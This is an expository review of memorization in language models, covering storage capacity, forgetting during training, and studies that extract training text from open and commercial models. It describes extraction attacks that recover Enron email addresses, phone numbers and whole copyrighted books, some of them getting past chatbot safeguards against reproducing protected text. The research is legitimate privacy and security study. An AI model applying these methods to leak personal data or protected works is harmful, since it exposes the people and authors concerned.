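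### Does accurate learning make leaks unavoidable?

These results might suggest that any good language model will leak some of its training text word for word, and there is a serious argument for that view. An image classifier's labels are separate from its images, but a language model's label at each position is the next token of the text, so a model that has memorized every label in a passage can recite it. And if a model can predict some tokens on a web page only by memorizing them, the training algorithm cannot determine from that page whether they will be useful again.

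The theorems don't prove that a useful model has to memorize private data, because they assume that the learner cannot tell useful rare examples from useless ones, which developers often can. For example, developers can recognize phone numbers by their format and remove them from the training data, and a model that cannot recite private phone numbers is hardly less useful.

The theorems also concern the information in a model's parameters, not what an attacker can extract. Brown and colleagues make this point about their own results, and their successful reconstructions came from small models trained on synthetic data. The test on *The Da Vinci Code* showed how large the difference between stored and extractable information can be in a real language model. Developers can also block outputs that match the training text. Even the claim about parameters may not hold widely. The survey *Trustworthy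 Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes it as unclear whether these results apply to more typical datasets.

The theory better supports a weaker claim, that limiting memorization reduces accuracy somewhat when the data has a long tail. Feldman calculated the added error for a ten-class problem with 5,000 subpopulations, assuming that no example's memorization score could exceed 0.5. The limit added about 1.5 percentage points of error with 50,000 training examples and 3.5 points with 10,000. If one dataset combined two such groups, the smaller group would lose more than twice as much accuracy under the same limit. Training with differential privacy imposes a limit of this kind, and other researchers have found that it reduces accuracy most for groups with few examples.

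## How much can a network memorize, and when in training?

The theorems in the previous section concern how much a network must store to be accurate. Researchers usually measure how much it can store by training it on random data, which has no patterns to learn and so has to be memorized. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit randomly assigned image labels. The same year, Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that networks often learn simple patterns before they fit noise.

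Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting parameters on the same random labels. All 20 learned the training labels. Their accuracy on new images stayed near chance, and as training continued, their predictions on these images became more confident but agreed less with one another. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on new images too.

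### Measuring storage in bits

Morris and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a measurement of capacity, using their compression-based definition of memorization. If the trained model gives a text x the probability P(x) and the reference model gives it R(x), the number of bits saved is

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\max\left(0,\ \log_2\frac{P(x)}{R(x)}\right)$$

The score cannot be negative, because an encoder with access to both models would use whichever gives the shorter code. For ordinary text, the reference is another language model trained on far more data. For random text, the exact reference is known, so every bit saved is memorized.

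The researchers generated random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. They trained GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps on datasets of increasing size. The models memorized small datasets completely, but beyond a certain dataset size the total number of stored bits stopped rising. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 35,700 sequences.

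Across model sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used little of the extra precision for storage. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the parameters that would store the most.

### When the data exceed the capacity

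Once a model has memorized as much as it can, doubling the number of random sequences in its training data halves the amount it stores about each one. Passages of real text share patterns, and Morris and colleagues found that total unintended memorization of real text rose with dataset size and then fell, as the model learned general patterns in place of details of particular passages.

The same experiments showed double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model or the dataset grows. The loss on new text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the data exceeded that capacity. The researchers suggest that a model without room to store every example separately has to save space by storing what the examples have in common.

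### Why leaks must be concentrated in a few texts

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, this comes to

$$\frac{3.6\times 8\times 10^{9}}{15\times 10^{12}}\approx 0.002\ \text{bits per token}$$

If a model memorized its training data evenly, a passage of 50 tokens would get about a tenth of a bit. That would make the passage only 7% more probable than under a model with only general knowledge, which is too small a difference for anyone to extract the text.

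Suppose a general model needs 3 bits per token to encode ordinary prose. A model that reproduces a particular 50-token passage nearly every time must have stored about 150 bits about it, which is as much capacity as the model has, on average, for 78,000 tokens of training data. Even if it used its entire capacity this way, it could reproduce at most 190 million such passages, or about one in 1,600 of those in its training data. So a model of this size that can recite some of its training text must have stored almost nothing specific about most of the rest.

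Morris and colleagues saw such concentration in a model with 20 million parameters, trained on more English text than it could memorize. They had removed all duplicates, which also account for a large share of what a model memorizes from ordinary training data. The texts with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. Seventeen of the top twenty contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from a single token.

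The calculation assumes that a capacity measured on random strings holds for a model 400 times larger than any in the experiment. But other experiments have found lower capacities, which would strengthen the conclusion.

### Why estimates of capacity differ

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) searched for the smallest model that could learn a list of random facts without error. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) used random strings of zeros and ones. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels.

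| Study | Material | What counted as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | sequences of 64 random tokens | every bit saved, even on half-learned sequences | about 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts, such as which entity is related to which | complete lists, learned without error | 2.0 to 2.2 for lists of 1,560 facts or more |
| Nguyen and colleagues | strings of 100 random binary digits | strings predicted with at least 90% accuracy | 0.5 to 1 |
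| Song and Ye | one random label for each four-token input | every bit saved on the labels | about 0.8 |

The results differ partly because the models were trained on each item a different number of times. Basareh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact but only 1 bit after 100. In their own experiments, Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures. Nguyen and colleagues made some strings far more common than others, so the rarest appeared only a few dozen times in training.

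The size of network needed to memorize a set of facts also depends on tuning. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the core of the network (everything except its token table) had to grow faster than the number of facts. When they tuned more settings, it grew much more slowly. They concluded that the width a network needs increases only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But each entity in their data had its own token, and the token table grew until it held 99% of all parameters. Counting the table, capacity levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter.

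Song and Ye trained with strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Both tend to discourage memorization. Their models were also tiny, with at most about 21,000 parameters in the capacity test, and had only one label of about 7 bits to learn from each example. These differences probably explain much of the gap between their figure and 3.6, but they all occurred together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Song and Ye describe their figure as the storage their models achieved, not an upper limit.

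All four estimates come from small models. The largest model Basareh and colleagues needed had about 320,000 parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues' largest one-layer model had 57 million.

### A race between memorizing and generalizing

If models generalize only because they run out of capacity to memorize, a model with spare capacity should memorize its data first. Song and Ye tested this on division modulo a prime number, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Small networks trained on such tasks sometimes show grokking, in which they fit the training examples early but get new ones right only much later.

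The researchers trained transformers of many sizes on half of all possible divisions modulo a given prime and measured how many epochs (passes through the data) each took to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. They then trained the same models on an equally large set of random labels and measured how long each took to memorize them. Many small models had more than enough capacity to memorize the divisions, but they learned the rule without memorizing them first, because learning the rule was faster.

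Larger models both memorized and learned the rule faster, but memorization time fell more steeply with size. Beyond a certain size, memorization came first and grokking appeared. Across ten primes, the size at which the two times were equal predicted almost perfectly which primes needed larger models before grokking began (a correlation of 0.99), although grokking typically began in models about a third smaller than that size.

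Memorization time depended mainly on f, the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx 12.1\,e^{11.1f}\ \text{epochs}$$

Data that filled a tenth of the capacity took about 37 epochs to memorize, and data that filled four tenths took about 1,000. So a model can generalize without first filling its capacity, at least on this task. The results from the invented dossiers in *TRAP* also support this, since models derived the portal numbers when the rule was easy and memorized them when it was hard. But division modulo a prime has one exact rule, and the researchers had to recalibrate their predictions for each training set-up. Nobody can yet use these predictions to calculate what a large language model will memorize.

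### How many presentations it takes

The formula also suggests that larger models memorize the same data in fewer passes because the data fill a smaller fraction of their capacity. Nguyen and colleagues found another reason, that networks get better at memorizing with practice. Halfway through training, they replaced all the random strings with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance at once but recovered much faster than it had risen at the start, even though the old strings contained no information about the new ones. After the switch, their largest one-layer model could memorize some strings from a single presentation.

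They traced this to the different roles of the attention and feed-forward layers in the one-layer models. A transformer's attention layers combine information from different positions in a text, and its feed-forward layers process the result at each position. The attention layers had learned a general way of telling strings apart, which also worked for new strings, while the feed-forward layers stored the strings themselves. By the end of training, the models had forgotten the first set of strings. When the researchers restored only the feed-forward layers saved before the switch, the models could again recall some of what they had forgotten.

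Attri and Guth found a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 images and counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 95%. With a fixed batch size, the number of presentations per image followed

$$t_{95}(n)=a+\frac{b}{n}$$

where n is the number of images, b was about 75,000, and a was 34.7 for random labels and 10.3 for true ones. By this formula, each random label takes about 59 presentations in the smallest dataset but only 36 in the largest. Multiplying by n gives a total of an + b presentations, which amounts to a fixed start-up cost plus a constant cost per image. This would fit a network that must first learn how to memorize, but the researchers did not identify the mechanism. The benefit also depended on the training settings. When they increased the batch size and learning rate with the dataset, it disappeared for the larger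 sets of random-pixel images.

### Forgetting during pretraining

A model can't keep everything it gains from its training text. In the OLMo 2 1B experiment described earlier, one exposure to a text made each token about 2% more probable, a gain of 0.03 bits. At a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store gains of that size for only about 110 billion tokens, far fewer than such models usually train on. Most of these gains must therefore fade or be replaced by general knowledge.

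Wei and colleagues observed such fading in 1-billion-parameter models by inserting texts only during certain parts of training. The finished model had not memorized texts that appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorized those from the last quarter better than texts spread over the whole run. In their 8-billion-parameter models, texts repeated the same number of times were memorized less strongly after training on 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion. They recommend placing sensitive text early in training, though they tested the effect of timing only in the smaller models.

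Text that a model can already recite seems to last much longer. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether the Pythia models, given 32 tokens of a training sequence, correctly produced the next 32. They examined the 23 million sequences used in the first sixth of the 12-billion-parameter model's training. By the end of training, the model could still recite 92% of the sequences it could recite at that earlier point.

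Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, offer an explanation based on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They estimated how updates from other training data changed the loss on memorized sequences. These updates tended to undo the memorization of sequences with more than five copies, particularly in the lower layers, so the model needed further copies to restore it. The updates interfered much less with memorized sequences that had five copies or fewer, which may be why a few copies were enough. The interference was weaker in larger models.

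### Predicting what a large model will memorize

Before an expensive training run, a developer would like to know whether the model will memorize a particular document. Biderman and colleagues tested whether smaller Pythia models could predict what the 12-billion-parameter model would memorize. The large model memorized 96% of the sequences that the 70-million-parameter model did, but these made up only 20% of everything it memorized. The share rose to 55% with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and to 80% with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which costs more than half as much to train as the large one. If a small model memorizes a document, the large model probably will too, but it may also memorize many documents that the small model did not.

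Early checkpoints had the same weakness. After a sixth of its training, the 12-billion-parameter model could recite only half of the sequences from that period that it could recite at the end. It had already trained on all of them, so it must have learned the other half from later copies or near-copies, or become better at predicting that kind of text.

Eichin and colleagues report that in the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on sequences the model would eventually memorize fell below the loss on other sequences within the first 1% of training. They take this as a sign that much memorization happens early. However, the rarer sequences were probably just easier to predict from the start. A sequence with at most five copies has less than a 5% chance of appearing in the first 1% of randomly ordered data, so the model could hardly have memorized it by then unless near-copies had appeared.

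The early loss still helps predict which sequences will be memorized. The researchers combined it with measures of how each sequence responds to training updates, and classified sequences with 91% accuracy at step 10,000 of about 143,000. The loss alone gave 84%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 88% and 77%. But the test used only 128 sequences, half of them memorized. Memorized sequences are much rarer in real training data, so the same error rate would produce many more false alarms for each correct warning. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on how models change during training, still lists the prediction of memorization as an open problem.

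### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Less is known about the later stages of training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined OLMo-2-7B after two rounds of fine-tuning. In the second round, forgetting of first-round examples was about four times lower for those that were already familiar after pretraining than for unfamiliar ones. The paper counted examples as familiar if their loss was low, so some may simply have been predictable. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that limited capacity makes some forgetting unavoidable during fine-tuning, and that mixing in pretraining data or text generated by the model itself greatly reduces it. That result concerns general abilities, which a model may lose without losing a particular memorized text.

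*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The researchers gave it only the standard opening of a conversation and sampled 100,000 outputs. The result may seem surprising, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers and does not directly train it to predict the questions. But the questions were public, so the underlying Qwen 2.5 model may have memorized them in pretraining. Running the same test on Qwen 2.5 would help settle whether it did.

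Reinforcement learning may also make previously memorized data easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports this effect after training on harmless facts. It tested models by requesting the email addresses of former employees of Enron, an American energy company whose internal emails became public after it collapsed. Some prompts named a person, and others requested as many addresses as the model could recall.

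## What training text can be extracted from language models?

The measured extraction rate depends on the prompts, the number of attempts and how closely the output must match the training text. Early studies searched a model's ordinary output for copied text. Later studies started from known passages and calculated how likely the model was to produce them, which revealed far more memorized text.

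### Searching a model's output

Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2 in 2020 without access to its training data, so they could not prompt it with the start of a known training passage. Instead, they generated three sets of 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each. In the first set, the model started from an empty prompt. In the second, the researchers made the first 20 tokens more random to vary how the samples began. In the third, each sample began with five to ten tokens from a web page.

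A low loss was a poor sign of memorization, because GPT-2 also had a low loss on lists of numbers and on text that repeated itself, such as "I love you. I love you." The better filters compared GPT-2's loss with a second measure of how predictable the text was, such as the loss of a smaller GPT-2 model or the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common file-compression program. A sample that GPT-2 predicted well but zlib could hardly shrink was a promising candidate for memorized text.

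The researchers ranked each set with six filters and picked 100 samples from near the top of each of the 18 rankings. Web searches and a check by OpenAI against the training data confirmed 604 distinct memorized examples among these 1,800 samples. The share of samples that were memorized was 67% when the prompt was web text and the filter used zlib, but 9% when the prompt was empty and the filter used GPT-2's loss alone. Most of the memorized text was public material such as news, log files and forum entries, but 16 examples contained private individuals' contact details.

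A search like this can show that a model leaks training text, but not how much it could leak, because it finds only what the model happens to produce.

### Prompting with known passages

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how much training text could be extracted from the GPT-Neo models. These models were trained on the Pile, a public dataset of 825 gigabytes of web pages, books, code and other text. The researchers used discoverable extraction with greedy decoding, prompts of up to 450 tokens, and continuations of 50 tokens, or about 25 words. Pairing a 50-token prompt with a 50-token continuation became standard only later.

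The main sample contained many more repeated passages than the Pile as a whole, so its percentages are useful mainly for comparing conditions. Between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. Larger models also predict unfamiliar text better, which could explain some of this increase, so the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web pages. It completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Memorization probably explains most of that gap, though GPT-2 may also have trained on less of some kinds of text found in the Pile.

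Longer prompts revealed more memorized text. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. A developer who tests only with short prompts will miss some of what the model has memorized. An attacker, however, can use a long prompt only for a document they already partly have.

Models can reveal memorized personal details even when the prompt is translated from its original language. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) translated English passages from the Pile into Italian, Spanish, French and German. Each passage led up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle, and several models, including GPT-Neo, still produced some of these details. Faithful translations worked better than loose paraphrases, and paraphrasing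 sharply reduced the success rate even in English.

The extractable share also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same amount. But passages that happen to be common may differ from rare ones in other ways. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on T5, a family of models that fill in missing words, they found that passages with about 140 copies were memorized more often than passages with slightly more. Most of the passages with about 140 copies consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict. The Hubble experiments avoid this problem by inserting texts a randomly chosen number of times.

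Greedy decoding can also produce a training passage other than the expected one, because several documents may share the same opening. Among passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of the outputs matched the expected continuation, while 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data. The researchers did not use this broader test in their main experiments because searching the whole dataset takes a lot of computation.

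Given 950-token prompts from a random sample of the Pile, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 7% of passages and the largest GPT-2 model completed 2%. Carlini and colleagues concluded that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from the 6-billion-parameter model but not from the GPT-2 model. This figure does not apply to other models. Even a 66-billion-parameter OPT model, trained on an overlapping but deduplicated dataset, memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. The researchers could not determine whether this was due to the careful preparation of the data or the different mix of text.

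### Removing duplicates

A more direct test of deduplication compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on different versions of C4, the collection of web pages. One version was the original, and another had no repeated strings of 50 tokens. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original, the model trained on the original memorized 3.6%, and the model trained on the deduplicated version memorized 1.2%.

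Deduplication stopped helping for passages with more than about 100 copies. The deduplicated model was especially likely to memorize passages with at least 408 copies, probably because the filter had missed many near-copies. A check for identical strings can miss a web page that appears in slightly different versions. OpenAI had also removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data, but Carlini and colleagues still extracted their 604 examples. A passage can remain duplicated after this kind of filtering if different pages quote it or if one page repeats it many times.

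### The chance of extraction

Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so the standard test classifies each passage as extractable or not after a single attempt. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this test can miss extractable text. They prompted Pythia 12B with 50 tokens of a training passage. The correct token was the most probable at each of the next 36 steps, but only the second most probable at the 37th. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the passage, though it would have completed the rest if it had taken the correct one.

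With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For this passage, the chance of generating it at least once is about 65% after six attempts and 95% after 17. Researchers can calculate p, the chance of generating it in a single attempt, without making any attempts. They run the model over the passage once and multiply the probabilities of its tokens.

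Hayes and colleagues applied this method to 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, but with enough attempts, sampling could extract 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Sampling had an upper limit because the researchers sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so no number of attempts could extract a passage that required a less probable token.

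The realistic number of attempts depends on the information sought. For a credit card number, one success in thousands of attempts may be enough, because an attacker can check each candidate against an outside source. Someone who makes only a few attempts will extract less than the greedy rate suggests, because sampling often misses passages that greedy decoding reproduces. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the share of emails with at least an even chance of extraction matched the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts.

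The choice of test can also change which model looks riskier. Pythia 1B leaked more of the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B under the greedy test, but GPT-Neo leaked more under the probabilistic test at every number of attempts.

### Whole books from open-weight models

A model can memorize individual works almost completely even when the average rate for a dataset is low. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked for such works in 14 models whose parameters are publicly available. They tested 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They picked half at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and works by writers who were suing Meta.

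The researchers moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time. At each position, they used the first 50 tokens as a prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce the other 50. They counted a continuation as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. Unique text from books outside the training data did not reach that level. They measured how much of each book the extracted continuations covered.

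By this method, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books and above 10% for many others. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. For each probability, it shows how much of each book was covered by continuations at least that likely.

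| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

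All three models were trained on Books3, so the presence of a book in the training data is a poor guide to how much of it can be extracted. Model size alone does not determine the amount for a particular book either. The two Llama models are similar in size but differ greatly on *Harry Potter*, and the much smaller Pythia model has the highest figure for *Sandman Slim* in the last column. Popular books may be easier to extract because other websites quote or copy them, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

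Longer prompts again revealed more, but with diminishing returns. Even with 800-token prompts, parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* remained below the threshold for Llama 3.1 70B.

Each prompt in this test contains 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage does not by itself mean that a model can write out a book. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. Continuing from its own output, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book. They used beam search, a decoding method that keeps several probable continuations at each step instead of one.

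### Whole books from commercial models

Companies usually offer their models as chatbots, with training and filters meant to stop them from reproducing long passages of protected text. Outsiders usually cannot choose the decoding method or see the token probabilities, so *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured the text that four such models produced in August and September 2025.

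The researchers supplied only the opening sentence or two of each book, so the rest of the text had to come from the model. They then matched the output to the book and kept only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words in these passages divided by the number of words in the book. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

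| Model | Near-verbatim recall |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The models' safeguards did not always prevent extraction, but *Harry Potter* was an extreme case. The researchers tested each model on eleven books still in copyright in the United States. Most of these tests extracted 10% or less of the book, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of each of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984* and two in the public domain, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. None of the models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel, or of a novel published in July 2025, after their training had ended.

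A small percentage of a book can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% amounted to about 3,200 words, and Grok 3 produced about 3,700 words, or 1.3%, of *A Game of Thrones*. A low score is also weak evidence that a model has memorized little. GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter* after the first chapter, so the test could not measure how much of the later chapters it had memorized.

The figures cannot be used to rank the four models, because the researchers used different settings for each and mostly reported the run that extracted the most text. The figures also do not apply to these models' successors, which may have different training data and safeguards. When Ahmed and colleagues checked again in December 2025, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

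### Near-exact copies

The usual tests of open-weight models reject a copy that differs from the original by a single space. Llama 2 70B had about a 78% chance of producing a nearly exact copy of one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, but less than a 0.1% chance of producing an exact one. The nearly exact copies typically differed in the spacing around a dash. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports this example and presents a way to include such copies when estimating the probability of extraction.

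Checking every possible near-copy is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ in at most two tokens. Random sampling would need about 100,000 attempts per passage to estimate a probability of 0.1% reliably. The researchers instead adapted beam search. At each step, their program extends 20 partial continuations with each of the 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. After the last token, it adds up the probabilities of the continuations it has found that are within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The total is a lower bound, because the program may have discarded some near-copies.

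They applied four tests to OLMo 2 32B, using 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data:

| What counts as a match | Extracted by one greedy attempt | Extracted with a probability of at least 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The highest rate is about four times the lowest for the same model and passages. This difference doesn't seem to come from looser matching of predictable text, since the rates for Wikipedia text written after the model's training stayed near zero.

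Exact matching can also understate how much extraction grows with model size. Counting near-copies added 76 extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. Many of the differences were in spelling or punctuation, which might reflect the different editions of the novel in the training data.

### Models that fill in blanks

All the tests so far, except the one on T5, use models that write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in some of them at each step, using the text on both sides. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that such models reproduce training text more often when they fill in fewer blanks per step.

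When a model fills in several tokens at the same step, it chooses each one independently. Suppose two blanks stand for a first name and a surname, and the model gives the correct token for each a probability of 0.5. If it fills in both at once, it gets both right 25% of the time. If having the correct first name in place raises the probability of the correct surname to 0.9, filling in the first name and then the surname succeeds 45% of the time. Luo and colleagues proved that, for a fixed order of filling, using more steps never lowers the chance of exact recovery. The proof assumes that more correct context never makes the remaining correct tokens less likely.

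In one test, diffusion models leaked much less personal information than left-to-right models when both were prompted with the text that came before it. However, the prompts left out the text that came after it, which diffusion models can also use.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 passages. They then revealed 50 tokens of each 100-token excerpt and tested whether the models could reproduce the rest. Revealing 25 tokens at each end extracted up to three times as many excerpts as revealing the first 50.

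In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models on Enron emails and hid only the email addresses and phone numbers, to simulate an attacker with a redacted copy of the training data. The models recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many addresses and numbers as they did from the preceding text alone. LLaDA recovered 40.5% of the email addresses, while Llama 2 7B, a left-to-right model of similar size, recovered 35.9% when given only the text before each address. Llama 2 did better than LLaDA when the researchers also used the text after each address to choose among Llama 2's guesses.

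Wang and Asokan fine-tuned the two diffusion models because the original training data is not available. Their results therefore show how the position of the revealed text affects extraction, but not how much of the pretraining data could be extracted from these models.

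## When does reproduced text prove memorization?

A model's output can match its training data because the model memorized the text, because the prompt revealed the text, or because the text was easy to predict. Some researchers wrongly count every match as memorization, even a match of a few words. Others observe that models can also complete text that was not in their training data, and wrongly conclude that matches are unreliable evidence of memorization.

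### Short matches and revealing prompts

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book after fine-tuning on other books. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the measurement behind this figure is invalid. Cooper led several of the extraction studies described above and published this criticism after people involved in copyright lawsuits asked him about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

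Liu and colleagues split each book into excerpts of roughly 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o summarized each excerpt at about half its length, keeping the sentences in order, and the fine-tuned model then wrote 100 versions of the excerpt from the summary. A book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book. The researchers counted every run of five or more words that also appeared anywhere in the book. If a phrase occurred six times in the book, one output containing it was enough to count all six.

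A five-word match is too short to show memorization. A capable model that writes 30,000 pieces of fiction will write "at the end of the" somewhere, whether or not it trained on the book. The summaries add to the problem because they often contain phrases from the original. The researchers discarded five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a summary that mentions two cups and a table can still lead a model to write "two cups on the table".

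The paper does not report running the same procedure on novels published after the models were trained, which would have shown how much of the coverage arises without memorization. Without that test, readers can't tell how much of the 85–90% figure comes from memorization. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, are real extraction. He also thinks it plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a lot of text that commercial models had already memorized.

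Extraction researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. That is a sensible minimum for prose but not for all text, because a model can continue a list of calendar dates for 50 tokens without having memorized it.

### Completing text that was filtered out

However, an exact completion does not prove that the exact text was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, for example, a model still completed the calendar dates after researchers had filtered them out. Morris and colleagues also doubt that extraction is reliable evidence, and they measure compression instead.

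The objection matters most when someone wants to prove that a company trained a model on a particular document. If other websites quoted a newspaper article, a model that reproduces the article may not have been trained on the newspaper's own page.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues reply that the filter may have missed near-copies, so the model may have memorized another version of the text.

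This is a good reply when near-copies did remain, but a match then shows only that the model trained on some version of the text, not which one. The reply also does not help with dates and other sequences that follow a rule. For those, researchers need to know how well the model predicts similar text it has never trained on.

### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues turn this requirement into a statistical test, which has five steps:

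1. Fix the model, the decoding method, the prompts and the score before looking at any results. The usual score is the probability that the model continues the opening of a passage with the correct text.
2. Choose the candidates, which are the passages to be tested, and a set of controls. The controls must be non-members, but otherwise resemble the candidates in source, format, length and anything else that could affect the score.
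3. Score all the candidates and controls in the same way.
4. Compare each candidate s with the N controls by computing its conformal p-value:

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N+1}$$

5. Claim that the model memorized the candidate if this value is no higher than α, a false-positive rate chosen in advance.

With 99 controls and an α of 5%, a candidate has a p-value of 3/100 if two controls score at least as high as it does, and the test supports a claim of memorization. If five controls do, the p-value is 6/100, which is too high to support the claim. A candidate therefore passes only if it scores higher than the fifth-highest control. In general, the threshold for N controls is the K-th highest control score, where K is α(N+1) rounded down.

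This limits false positives because the score of a non-member chosen in the same way as the controls is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, a property statisticians call exchangeability. A non-member therefore has at most a 5% chance of landing in the top five, whatever the distribution of scores. But 99 controls can never give a p-value below 1%, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

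The test also guards against false claims of memorization when prompts contain the answer. If researchers tell a model to repeat each passage, controls score as high as candidates, so the threshold rises and the test doesn't support a claim of memorization. Carlini and colleagues ruled out such prompts in 2020, but a ban works only if researchers notice that a prompt reveals the text.

The guarantee depends on the controls. If they are harder to predict than the candidates for reasons unrelated to training, the threshold will be too low and the test will flag too many texts. If the controls include a text the model was trained on, that text can raise the threshold and cause the test to miss real memorization.

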